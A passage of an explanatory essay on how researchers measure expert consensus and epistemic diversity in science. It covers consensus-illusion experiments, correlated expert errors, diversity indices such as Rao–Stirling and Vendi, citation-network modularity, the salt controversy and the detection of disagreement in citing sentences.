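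In the first experiment, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A baseline group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

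Ratings were 15 points above the baseline in the group with four optimistic experts and 13 points above it in the group with one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Poor memory did not explain the result, since the pattern was the same among people who correctly identified every source. Participants might have assumed that journalists check their experts, so the second experiment replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax policy. The gains were 12 and 11 points, or 14 and 11 when participants had to identify the sources before giving their ratings.

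In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked whether articles with separate sources were more believable than articles with a common source. Half of the participants said yes, a third thought the two equally believable, and 16 per cent preferred the common source. Among those who said yes, the gains were 20 points with separate experts and 14 with one. This 6-point gap was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that even these people were subject to the illusion. But the comparison involved only 79 people and could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

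The effect mostly disappeared when the subject was a bear on a school campus. Four separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles citing one witness raised it by only 4. People can therefore recognise when several articles report the same sighting, rather than just counting articles.

Later work has mostly found a weaker or more limited illusion. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. That attempt appears in Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates*, a collection of 176 replications by graduate students, of which 49 per cent succeeded. Boyce and colleagues do not treat a failure in this collection as proof that the original result was false, since some replications had too few participants or other problems.

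In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues tested whether the illusion survives more repetition. Participants saw up to ten mock social-media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, each citing a different expert or all citing the same one. After the first four favourable posts, confidence had risen about equally in both groups, but it then kept rising in the group with different experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment with posts against the crops had the same result, though both experiments used only this topic, on which few people have strong views.

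Individuals also differ in how they respond to consensus. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real-world claims each. Almost all moved towards the consensus, and it made no difference to most of them whether its members had used separate sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23 per cent consistently gave more weight to independent agreement.

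Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. Four witnesses who see a bear have four separate observations, but four economists probably use the same official statistics and learned similar models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent economists, so a reader is close to right not to be much more convinced by four than by one. This explanation is consistent with an earlier study by Connor Desai and two colleagues, in which participants did favour independent sources when the researchers strongly emphasised the independence. But it doesn't explain why four articles citing one economist were so much more convincing than one article. None of these experiments asked researchers to judge a consensus in their own field, so they don't show how well experts would do.

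### Correlated beliefs and correlated errors

Good experts' opinions will also be correlated, because they are all tracking the same truth. Doctors who can recognise measles will agree about which patients have it. Discounting their agreement because their opinions are correlated would penalise them for being competent.

Agreement can be a sign of competence, because people who know the answer tend to give similar answers, while people who guess are likely to give different ones. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, studied this inference with simulations and six experiments on 1,197 British participants. The participants judged informants to be more accurate and competent when they agreed with one another, even with no prior information about them. Participants drew weaker conclusions when the informants were systematically biased.

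But the r in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors. Experts who all track the truth can have highly correlated beliefs even if their errors are unrelated. The jury theorem likewise requires their judgments to be independent only after accounting for the true answer. Correlation that arises because experts track the truth is therefore no reason to reduce the effective number.

Correlation that comes from tracking the true values can look identical to correlation that comes from shared errors. For example, experts in two fields might estimate many quantities, with errors unrelated to the size of the true values. In field A, the true values have a variance of 9, and each expert's errors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anyone else's. In field B, the true values have a variance of 4, and each expert's errors have a variance of 6 and a correlation of 5/6 with any other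 expert's. In both fields, each expert's estimates have a variance of 10 and any two experts' estimates have a correlation of 0.9, so nobody could tell the fields apart from the estimates alone. But 100 experts are as informative as 100 independent ones in field A and only 1.2 in field B.

On a single question, shared errors can even make a field look more reliable, because an error that moves every estimate in the same direction adds nothing to the disagreement between experts. Suppose 100 experts each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r = 0.2. An observer who judged their precision by how much they disagree would expect their average to be off by about 0.09. The correct figure is about 0.46, five times as large.

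An error is the difference between what experts believed and the truth, so it can be measured only after someone has established the truth. Before 1956, cytologists had no independent figure to check their count of 48 human chromosomes against.

Researchers can estimate r from questions that have since been settled. This works best in fields where questions are settled regularly, such as weather forecasting. Elsewhere, the settled questions may be the easier ones, and experts may rely on different assumptions for the rest. For example, a good record of counting large, well-separated chromosomes in other species would have been a poor guide to the accuracy of the human count.

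Where no such record exists, researchers can look for possible sources of shared error, such as common data, reading or teachers. These are easier to observe than the errors themselves, but they also spread correct beliefs. Two chemists who learned the atomic weight of oxygen from the same textbook share an error only if the textbook is wrong.

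## How to express diversity as a number

To detect convergence, researchers need a number for how large the differences within a field are. They have proposed dozens of measures, and two of them can give opposite results on whether the same field has become more or less diverse.

Gläser, Heinz and Havemann (2015), in *Epistemic Diversity as Distribution of Paper Dissimilarities*, define epistemic diversity as a property of the knowledge claims that a field's researchers publish. A knowledge claim is a claim that some new piece of knowledge is true, and a paper usually contains several. The definition excludes informal knowledge, instruments and researchers' training, so the unpublished count of 46 chromosomes in liver cells added nothing to the epistemic diversity of cytology in 1955.

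Gläser and colleagues were responding to fears that science policy was making research more uniform. One study they cite found that Dutch universities responded to political signals in similar ways, which helped cause one field to disappear and another to stagnate. But they thought the wider debate lacked theory and evidence, and that people rarely made clear what they meant by diversity.

### Variety, evenness and disparity

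Most measures come from ecology, where researchers sort the animals or plants of a habitat into species. The diversity of such a collection has three components:

- variety: how many types there are;
- evenness: how equally the members are spread over the types;
- disparity: how much the types differ from one another.

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) found these components in disciplines from economics to archaeology and argued that none is enough alone. Stirling's term for evenness is "balance". A community of twenty beetle species is less diverse than one with fewer species that include insects, reptiles and mammals. But disparity counts for little if nearly everything belongs to one type. A country that uses three very different energy sources but gets 90 per cent of its energy from one of them may have a less diverse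 supply than a country that uses three similar sources equally.

To see how the measures work, suppose a field has published 100 papers on the cause of a disease. Eighty look for a faulty gene, ten attribute the disease to a virus, and ten attribute it to a close relative of that virus. The shares of the three approaches are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the distance between the gene approach and each virus approach is 0.9, and the distance between the two virus approaches is 0.2.

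### The effective number of approaches

Shannon entropy combines variety and evenness. If p_i is the share of approach i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy measures how uncertain you would be about the approach of a paper picked at random. It is 0 if all papers take the same approach and highest if every approach has an equal share of papers. The disease field has an entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.10 for three approaches with equal shares.

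These values are hard to interpret because entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of types. A field with six equally common approaches has an entropy of 1.79, only 63 per cent more than a field with three. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, recommends converting entropy into an effective number of types by raising e to the power H. By this measure, the disease field is as diverse as a field with about 1.9 equally common approaches.

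This effective number is one of a family called Hill numbers, after the ecologist M. O. Hill:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q sets how much weight common approaches get. With q = 0, the formula counts the approaches, and as q approaches 1, it gives the exponential of entropy. With q = 2, it gives the inverse Simpson number, which for the disease field is 1 / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5. The 0.66 is the probability that two papers picked at random take the same approach, if the same paper can be picked twice.

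Every Hill number equals 3 if the three shares are equal. If two fields of equal size have the same pattern of shares but no approaches in common, merging them doubles the effective number, as one would expect. But Hill numbers omit disparity, so the disease field would score the same if the ten papers on the second virus blamed diet instead.

### Adding the distances between approaches

The Rao–Stirling index takes disparity into account by weighting each pair of approaches by the distance d_ij between them:

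Δ = Σ d_ij p_i p_j, summed over all i ≠ j

The index is the average distance between two papers picked at random. In the disease field, each of the two gene–virus pairs contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, and the virus–virus pair contributes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. The sum includes each pair in both orders, so the index is 2 × 0.146, or about 0.29. With equal shares it would be 0.44. Stirling's own formula counts each pair once, which halves both values, so indices from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

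Because the index uses distances, it depends less than Hill numbers do on how the analyst divides papers into types. Suppose the three approaches have equal shares and a second analyst treats the two viruses as one approach. The inverse Simpson number falls from 3 to 1.8, although the papers are the same. The Rao–Stirling index falls only from 0.44 to 0.40.

One drawback is that the index cannot exceed 1 if the distances don't, so it rises less and less as a field becomes more diverse. If all approaches are equally common and completely dissimilar, the index is 0.67 with three approaches, 0.83 with six and 0.92 with twelve. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) criticises average dissimilarity for this reason and proposes an effective number that takes similarity into account.

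To calculate the Vendi score for n papers, one makes an n × n table K of the similarities between them, with 1 for each paper's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues gives a set of numbers λ_i that are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly, they divide the collection among independent directions of difference. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

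The score is n if all n papers are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. If similarity is 1 minus distance, the eigenvalues for the disease field are about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the rest are zero. The two virus approaches, each with a share of 0.1, count almost as a single approach with a share of 0.18. The field's score is 1.75, and it would be 2.34 if the approaches had equal shares.

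### When the indices disagree

Suppose the disease field starts with equal shares, then some virus researchers switch to genes until the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The inverse Simpson number falls from 3 to 2.7, which indicates less diversity. But the Rao–Stirling index rises from 0.44 to 0.48, because gene papers, which are unlike the rest, have replaced some of the virus papers, which are much like one another.

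| Measure | Components captured | Shares 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approaches | Variety | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exponential of entropy | Variety, evenness | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Inverse Simpson number | Variety, evenness | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Rao–Stirling index | All three | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Vendi score | All three | 1.75 | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Stirling requires a good index to be highest when shares are equal, other things being the same, and says his index meets this requirement. The example shows that his index can be highest at unequal shares when some approaches are closer together than others. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to know. Equal thirds look more diverse if the two viruses are separate hypotheses that both need testing, but if they are versions of one idea, it is more even to have half the field on genes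 and half on viruses.

Real rankings can also depend on the index. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) objected that the Rao–Stirling formula has only two factors, shares and distances, so it cannot distinguish three components. He instead multiplied together separate measures of the components, and applied both indices to the patents of twenty cities. Rotterdam was joint second on Rao–Stirling but sixteenth on the new index, and Shanghai moved to first place. A serious flaw in his index is that its evenness factor, the Gini coefficient, rises as shares become less even, so the index rewards concentration.

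Such conflicts have damaged trust in closely related measures of interdisciplinary research. Donner and Blümel (2024), in *Towards a valid bibliometric measure of epistemic breadth of researchers*, quote a review by Wang and Schneider that found these measures inconsistent and recommended that policy studies stop using them.

Indices built from pairwise distances can also miss whether all approaches in a field share an assumption or only pairs of them do. Van Dam demonstrates this with industries and the occupations they employ, but it applies equally to approaches and their assumptions. Suppose three approaches rest on three assumptions each, and any two have exactly one in common. In one field, all three approaches share the same assumption, while in another, each pair shares a different one. The pairwise distances are identical, so the Rao–Stirling index and the Vendi score cannot distinguish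 the fields, although a single false assumption could undermine all three approaches only in the first.

Van Dam's measure, which compares the features of all the types at once, does distinguish them. But the field with the common premise scores higher, 2.08 against 1.89, because it has seven assumptions in total and the other has six. A high diversity score therefore doesn't prove that a field lacks a common premise.

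An overall number also does not show whether diversity lies within research groups or between them. Suppose a field has two equally common approaches and two research groups. Its effective number is 2 whether each group uses both approaches equally or each uses only one. Ecologists distinguish these cases by expressing the total as the average diversity within groups multiplied by the diversity between groups. This gives 2 × 1 if both groups use both approaches and 1 × 2 if each group uses only one.

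A single change can reduce diversity within groups but increase it when the groups are pooled. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had language models propose research ideas with or without a set of papers to draw on. Ideas based on the same set were 6 to 18 per cent less diverse than ideas produced without papers. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10 to 18 per cent more diversity than using no papers.

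### Comparing papers without sorting them into topics

All the calculations for the disease field assumed that each paper belongs to one approach. Gläser and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for scientific topics. They define a topic as a focus on some body of knowledge that several researchers share and use to choose problems and methods or interpret data. A paper usually draws on more than one topic. For example, it may apply a theory from one topic to an object from another. Topics can also lie inside one another. A paper about the h-index, a score for a researcher's citation record, belongs wholly to both the h-index topic and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, so splitting it between the two would misdescribe it.

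Topics also change as researchers add to them. A new result can connect two barely related topics, or turn one into a special case of the other, which changes the distance between them that an index is supposed to use. By contrast, the arrival of a new species in a forest doesn't change how much an oak differs from a beech.

Their alternative is to drop the topics and measure how far apart the papers are. They start from bibliographic coupling, the similarity of two papers measured by the references they share. Used directly, it treats all pairs with no common reference as equally dissimilar, which they surely are not. So Gläser and colleagues compare each paper's "view" of the whole network:

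1. Link papers that share references, with a shorter link where the overlap is greater.
2. Find the shortest path between every two papers.
3. For each paper, rank the papers in the network from nearest to farthest. This ranking is the paper's view.
4. Calculate the rank correlation r between the views of two papers, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.
5. Convert it to a distance, (1 − r) / 2.

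Suppose paper P is closest to paper X, then Y, then Z, while paper Q is closest to Y, then X, then Z. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, so the distance between P and Q is 0.25. If Q's order were Z, Y, X, the distance would be 1. Unrelated rankings give a distance of about 0.5.

Gläser and colleagues summarise a field by the median distance between all pairs of its papers. The median was 0.32 for 492 papers in information science and 0.27 for 14,770 papers in astronomy and astrophysics, corresponding to rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.46. They conclude that information science is much more diverse, but the astronomy network has thirty times as many papers, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to size.

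They also checked whether grouping papers by these distances would recover three topics they had identified by hand. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result was 0.95 for the h-index, 0.86 for bibliometrics and 0.53 for webometrics, the study of the web by similar methods. So the distances reflect subject matter fairly well, at least for compact topics.

Donner and Blümel accept the objection to fixed topics, and they tested another distance between papers, calculated from the texts with a language model. They compared 86 scientists who had won fellowships to move into biology from another discipline with 86 similar scientists chosen at random. The switchers' publications should be more varied, and by this measure they were in 72 per cent of the pairs. This supports using distances between papers, though the test covered individual careers and not whole fields.

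The average or median distance may not be the best summary of all the pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) built series of text collections, each series varying only in variety, evenness or disparity, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to one component alone, and disparity was the hardest to detect. The average distance between texts did worse than several other measures, including the Vendi score. They did not test the median distance between views, but it uses the same kind of information as the average.

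### Comparing a field with its own past

Gläser and colleagues doubted whether their measure could compare one year with another, because the literature of most fields keeps growing. A new paper with at least two links can shorten paths all over the network, which changes the distances between papers unrelated to it. New knowledge, however, directly affects only the knowledge it connects to. The group wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether a series of yearly values would mean anything.

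One remedy is to take samples of the same size from each period. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted the different phrases in every 10,000 phrases from article titles, or about 3,000 articles. The count rose over the long run in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, but only by a factor of a few, while the number of papers grew a hundredfold or more. It also moved independently of output. The number of physics papers fell to a fifth of its earlier level during the Second World War without lowering the count, and the count grew fastest in the 1970s, when output was flat. Milojević warns against using the count to compare fields, because title conventions vary. The method also treats synonyms as different phrases and ignores how much phrases differ in meaning.

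Samples of equal size can still mislead, because a small sample covers most of a uniform collection but misses many rare items in a varied one. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, dealt with this problem in a study of language models' answers on 155 topics. They used software to split the answers into single claims and grouped claims that meant the same. In 2015, Gläser and colleagues had thought it impossible to split scientific papers into claims this way. Wright, Masud and colleagues used the number of claims that occurred only once or twice to estimate how much of the full range each sample covered, then cut all samples to the same coverage before calculating an effective number. The newer models generally gave more diverse answers than the older ones, but their answers were still less diverse than web search results.

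Even after both corrections, a diversity score can fall when nobody has abandoned an approach, because it is calculated from shares. If the disease field used to publish ten papers a year on each approach, and now publishes 80 on genes and ten on each virus, the inverse Simpson number has fallen from 3 to 1.5 and the Rao–Stirling index from 0.44 to 0.29. The number of people still doing virus research is more informative than its share if the worry is that the research might die out, but the share matters more if the worry is that newcomers will hear only about genes.

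### How much diversity is enough

None of these numbers has a threshold below which a field is in trouble. Stirling points out that diversity is rarely a "free lunch", because diversifying means giving resources to options that look less promising. He proposes adding a diversity term to the expected performance of the options:

value = Σ s_i p_i + δ × Δ

Here s_i is the expected performance of option i, Δ is the diversity index, and δ is the weight that somebody gives to diversity. (The full version also allows for interactions between options.)

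Suppose people in the disease field rate the gene approach at 1 and each virus approach at 0.6, and measure diversity with the Rao–Stirling index as calculated above. Anyone whose δ is below about 0.22 should then want every researcher to work on genes. For someone with a δ of about 0.36, the existing division of 80, 10 and 10 is ideal. With a δ of 1, the best division puts about 59 per cent of the field on genes and just over 20 per cent on each virus.

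The formula can therefore justify almost any division, depending on δ. Stirling treats both δ and the performance ratings as matters of judgement. Choosing δ on better grounds would require knowing how much a field gains by continuing to pursue less promising approaches. Gläser and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody could yet give a specific argument for how much diversity a field needs or how much is too much.

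## Citation overlap

Researchers who look for convergence in sources usually start with reference lists, because these are public and go back as far as the papers do. The lists are an imperfect record of what authors read, since authors leave out works that everyone in the field already knows and cite others out of courtesy or to attack them. But two papers that cite much of the same literature probably rely on some of the same evidence, and a flaw in that evidence could cause errors in both.

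### Comparing two papers

Bibliographic coupling compares papers by the references they share. Suppose one paper has 30 references, another has 40, and 12 works appear in both lists. The raw count of 12 favours papers with long lists, so analysts often divide it by the square root of the product of the two lengths. The result is the cosine similarity:

12 / √(30 × 40) = 12 / 34.6 ≈ 0.35

The Jaccard index divides the number of works that two reference lists share by the number of different works in the two lists combined. It is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Two lists that share 12 works and contain 58 different works between them score 0.21. The choice of measure may not matter much when the aim is to find groups of related papers. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* (Adams and Light, 2014) reports similar results for HIV/AIDS research with the Jaccard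 index, another overlap measure and raw counts.

Co-citation measures how often later papers cite two papers together. If 30 later papers cite A, 40 cite B and 12 cite both, the cosine similarity of A and B is again 0.35. Reference lists don't change after publication, so bibliographic coupling shows what two papers had in common when they were written, while co-citation changes as later researchers cite them. Two rival papers that draw on different literatures may have a low coupling score but a high co-citation score, because reviews of the dispute cite both.

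Co-citation maps also tend to favour famous works. *Mapping five decades of high-intensity interval training research (1977–2026)* mapped the 50 works cited most often by about 5,100 articles on this kind of exercise. The map had four groups with only weak divisions between them, but 1,218 of the 1,225 possible pairs of works had appeared together in at least one reference list. That is not surprising when each work has at least 126 citing articles. The map would miss a school of thought whose works had fewer citations than that.

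### Modularity and what changes it

Once analysts have linked a field's papers, they can ask whether the network falls into groups. Modularity is a score for how far a network's links fall inside groups compared with a random network. For a given division into groups, it is

Q = Σ [L_c / L − (d_c / 2L)²]

Here L is the number of links in the network, and L_c is the number inside group c. Every link has two ends, and d_c is the number of ends that belong to papers in group c. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if someone joined the ends at random.

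Suppose a network has 100 links, with 40 inside each of two groups and 20 between them. Each group has half of the link ends, so random joining would put a quarter of all links inside each group, or half in total. Modularity is the actual share of links inside groups minus this expected share, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the links between the groups fall from 20 to 10 and the total stays the same, modularity rises to 0.4.

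Modularity can also rise because there are more groups. With four equal groups, chance alone would put only 25 per cent of links inside groups, so if 80 per cent are inside, modularity is 0.55. The share of links that cross a boundary is still 20 per cent. Adams and Light found the reverse effect in the 16,907 items that two HIV/AIDS journals had published by 2008. Modularity rose over two decades, but it fell sharply after 1999, when both journals began to label articles as basic, clinical or social science. They attribute the fall mainly to a smaller number of groups. The remaining groups were about as separate as before.

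Modularity also falls when one group shrinks. In the network with two equal groups, a fifth of each group's link ends lead to the other group. Suppose one group shrinks to 10 per cent of all link ends, and a fifth of these still lead outside. Modularity falls from 0.3 to 0.14, although the smaller group is just as inward-looking as before. An observer who saw only the score might conclude that the group's members had adopted the other group's views, even if they had actually retired or lost their funding.

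Analysts seldom know the groups in advance, so they use software that searches for the division with the highest modularity. As *Modularity maximization considered harmful* warns, this search finds spurious groups even in random networks, because it picks out accidental clusters. The remedy is to compare the real network with random ones. *Knowledge Evolution in Physics Research* (2017) did this for about half a million physics papers, linked by shared references, and found that the groups were statistically significant.

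The search can also miss small groups. Berry, Hendrickson and colleagues (2011), in *Tolerating the Community Detection Resolution Limit with Edge Weighting*, describe a proof that it may fail to detect groups with fewer than √(L/2) links, where L is the number of links in the network. In a network of 20,000 links, the threshold is 100, so the software could merge a small dissenting school with a larger neighbour.

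### The salt controversy

In a field with an open dispute, researchers can classify papers by their conclusions and then check whether the conclusions predict who cites whom. Trinquart, Johns and Galea, in *Why do we think we know what we know?* (2016), did this for the dispute over whether a whole population would benefit from eating less salt. Proponents of salt reduction argue that salt raises blood pressure and therefore causes heart attacks and strokes. Opponents argue that too little salt is also harmful, which may cancel the benefit.

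The search found 269 reports from 1978 to 2014. Trinquart and Galea each classified every report by the conclusion in its abstract, or by statements in the full text if the abstract had none.

| Type of report | Supportive | Contradictory | Inconclusive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 27 | 34 | 7 | 68 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Comments, letters and narrative reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 | 176 |
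| Total | 146 (54%) | 88 (33%) | 35 (13%) | 269 |

There were 2,156 citations among these reports. If conclusions had no influence on citing, about 42 per cent of them (0.54² + 0.33² + 0.13²) would link reports with the same conclusion. This baseline is too crude because it ignores publication date and type of report. A report cannot cite one that appears years later, and primary studies received 22 citations on average, compared with 4 for comments, letters and narrative reviews. Most of the supportive reports were in this less-cited group, and the contradictory side had more primary studies, so supporters would have cited the other side fairly often even if they preferred their own.

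Trinquart and colleagues therefore used an exponential random graph model. It treats the real network as one of many that could have arisen, and gives every possible citation a probability p that depends on the two reports:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (1 if the conclusions match, otherwise 0) + other terms

The other terms cover the type of the cited report, the gap between the two publication years and the difference between the journals' impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited). Software then estimates the values of a, b and the remaining coefficients that best fit the real citations. The odds ratio e^b is the odds of citing a report with the same conclusion divided by the odds of citing an otherwise identical report with a different conclusion.

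The odds ratio for citing a paper with the same conclusion, rather than a different one, was 1.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65). If a report had a 10 per cent chance of citing a paper with a different conclusion, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of citing an otherwise similar paper with the same conclusion. The type of paper mattered much more. Compared with a comment, letter or narrative review, a primary study had almost ten times the odds of being cited, and a systematic review had more than six times the odds.

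Trinquart and colleagues describe "strong polarization" and a community apparently divided into two silos. The citations alone give only moderate support for this, because each side still cited the other a good deal. Some of the preference for same-side papers may also come from people citing their own earlier work. However, the study did not record whether citations were favourable. If many citations of the other side were attacks, the odds ratio of 1.51 understates the division.

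The division looks much sharper in the co-authorship network, which had 643 authors. Trinquart and colleagues classified 337 of them as supportive, 178 as contradictory and 128 as inconclusive. They then calculated an index:

(links between positions − links within positions) / all links

The index is −1 if people write only with those who share their position and +1 if they write only with those who don't. It came to −0.67, so about five in six links joined people with the same position. With these group sizes, choosing co-authors at random would give an index of about +0.22. But the comparison exaggerates the division, because Trinquart and colleagues inferred positions from the reports people had signed. Two people who signed the same report will therefore tend to have the same position in the data, even if they privately disagree.

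About a quarter of the authors wrote 75 per cent of the supportive reports, and the same was true of the contradictory ones, whereas the inconclusive reports came from a wider range of people. Systematic reviews differed widely in which primary studies they included.

In an invited commentary, *The salt wars described but not explained*, the epidemiologist Bruce Neal had little doubt that the citing habits were real, but he objected that Trinquart and colleagues had not assessed the quality of the research on either side. "Debate and polarization do not necessarily indicate true uncertainty", he wrote, giving climate change as an example. Journals gain readers and citations from controversy, and food companies have a commercial interest in prolonging this one. Neal thought the evidence as a whole favoured eating less salt. He also declared that he chaired the Australian division of World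 Action on Salt and Health, which campaigns for salt reduction.

Neal's point about quality holds whichever side is right about salt. If one side's studies are poor, a careful researcher on the other side will cite them less often, and this will appear in the model as a preference for like-minded work. The model's controls for report type and journal impact factor are only rough proxies for quality.

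### Whether divisions fade as a field agrees

If rival camps mainly cite their own members, the division in citations should fade as the camps come to agree. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) proposed detecting consensus this way, without asking experts to judge the literature. They drew on the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that a settled fact is like a "black box", which scientists use without looking inside.

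The method has five steps:

1. Search a database for all papers on the question.
2. Divide them into overlapping periods, each about as long as the typical age of the works that papers cite.
3. Draw the citation network for each period and use software to find its groups.
4. Calculate the modularity and adjust it for the number of papers, since the score depends on the size of the network.
5. Look for a period in which the adjusted score falls to a low level and stays there.

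Shwed and Bearman found that as consensus formed, divisions became less important to the structure of the citation network. Their settled cases included that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They applied the same analysis to two questions they treated as contested: whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines are linked to autism.

Shwed and Bearman distinguished three patterns. In a "spiral" pattern, researchers quickly settle the first question and move on to new ones, as in climate research. In a "cyclical" pattern, they keep returning to old questions, as in research on smoking in the 1950s. Research on autism and vaccines had a "flat" pattern, which Shwed and Bearman attribute to scientists answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field. A literature can therefore keep growing on a question that few researchers in the field consider open.

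The method could help courts judge whether experts agree. In 2013, when the US Supreme Court was considering two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether children were worse off with parents of the same sex. Adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, used the method to test this claim on 19,430 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell steeply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, similar to the spiral pattern of climate research.

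Adams and Light read the most-cited tenth of the papers from four periods, because low modularity does not show what a field has agreed on. Papers from the period ending in 1985 had mixed results. By 1990, researchers were increasingly comparing single parents with single parents, to separate the effects of sexual orientation and family break-up. Papers from the periods ending in 2000 and 2010 overwhelmingly found no differences, and the few exceptions found advantages for the children of same-sex parents.

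The search terms also brought in many irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins. Adams and Light therefore repeated the analysis on three smaller networks of 523 to 2,912 publications, which they built outwards from the works cited in three court briefs and a paediatric journal's statement. The same decline appeared each time, though it came later in the networks closest to those cited works. This shows that irrelevant papers did not cause the decline. However, the briefs and the statement had argued that a consensus existed, and probably cited little work that contradicted it.

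Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, made the more basic objection that Shwed and Bearman had treated all citations alike, although some are hostile. They extended modularity to include negative links and showed that even a small proportion of these could change the groups considerably. They argued that unless hostile citations are separated from the rest, the groups in a citation network are specialised subfields, not opposing camps. They also doubted that a lack of citations indicates disagreement.

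In the parenting literature, for example, the sociologist Mark Regnerus published an article in 2012 critical of the "no differences" view, and several supporters of that view cited it only to refute it. Such citations place the dissenter closer to the majority in an ordinary citation network, so two camps that attack each other in every paper could look united.

Adams and Light found that the three largest groups in the HIV/AIDS literature corresponded to clinical, basic and social research, which supports the argument about subfields. Immunologists and sociologists can cite different works without disagreeing about anything.

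Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood the role of groups in the procedure. They also called the proposed solution self-defeating, because someone has to decide which citations are hostile, and an expert who does so can introduce the bias the method was meant to avoid.

This describes the drawback fairly, but it doesn't answer the objection. Adams and Light still had to read papers to find out what the consensus was, so an analysis without human judgement could not have settled the legal question. The method is most useful for showing when the structure of a literature changed. Someone who knows the field then has to judge whether the rivals had come to agree, lost interest or split into specialities.

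### Finding disagreement in citing sentences

One way to rely less on experts is to look for standard phrases in the sentences that contain citations. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) did this for about four million articles from 2000 to 2015 in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*. They chose 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", and four sets of words for what people might disagree about (studies, ideas, methods and results). They searched for each signal term alone and with each of the four sets, for a total of 65 searches.

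They then drew about 50 sentences from each search's results, and two team members independently judged whether each sentence described a scientific disagreement. They kept only the 23 searches in which both judges accepted at least 80 per cent of the sentences. "No consensus" did best, while "differ" and "contrast" also appeared in many sentences that did not describe scientific disagreements.

The remaining searches identified 0.31 per cent of all citing sentences as disagreement. The share varied tenfold between broad fields:

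| Field | Citing sentences with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

In the physical sciences and engineering, the rate of disagreement fell by 35 per cent between 2000 and 2015. Researchers in these fields may have converged in their conclusions, and Lamers and colleagues suggest that some fields may have entered a period of Kuhn's normal science. They also mention the growth of collaboration, since larger teams have to settle their differences before they publish. In that case, some of the disagreement would still occur but would not appear in published papers.

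As a check, the team compared authors' citations to other people's work with citations to their own. As one would expect, disagreement was 2.4 times as common when authors cited other people. Among individual topics, the method picked out a long dispute about how a large block of the earth's crust in northern China formed.

The method also makes mistakes that a human reader would not. It counted discussions of party politics as scientific debate, and one of the papers with the most apparent disagreement was about using debates in the classroom. It also counted the surname of a geologist, Debat, as a sign of disagreement. Such errors are a small minority of the sentences overall, but they could distort the results for a single small field.

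The figure of 0.31 per cent is much lower than the true rate because the team preferred to miss cases rather than include false ones. An earlier machine-learning study of the *Journal of Immunology* classed about 2 per cent of references as negative. Some of the counted sentences also do not criticize the work they cite. Someone who writes that a question "remains controversial" may cite papers from both sides without taking a side. An analyst building a network with negative links, as Bruggeman and colleagues proposed, would have to separate such sentences from direct criticism.

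Lamers and colleagues also found that, in the year after first being cited in a context of disagreement, papers received 98 per cent as many citations as similar papers did. Citation totals are therefore little help in spotting disputed results.

Even a perfect list of disagreements would miss an assumption that nobody questions, such as the 48 human chromosomes before 1956.

### Attention in large fields

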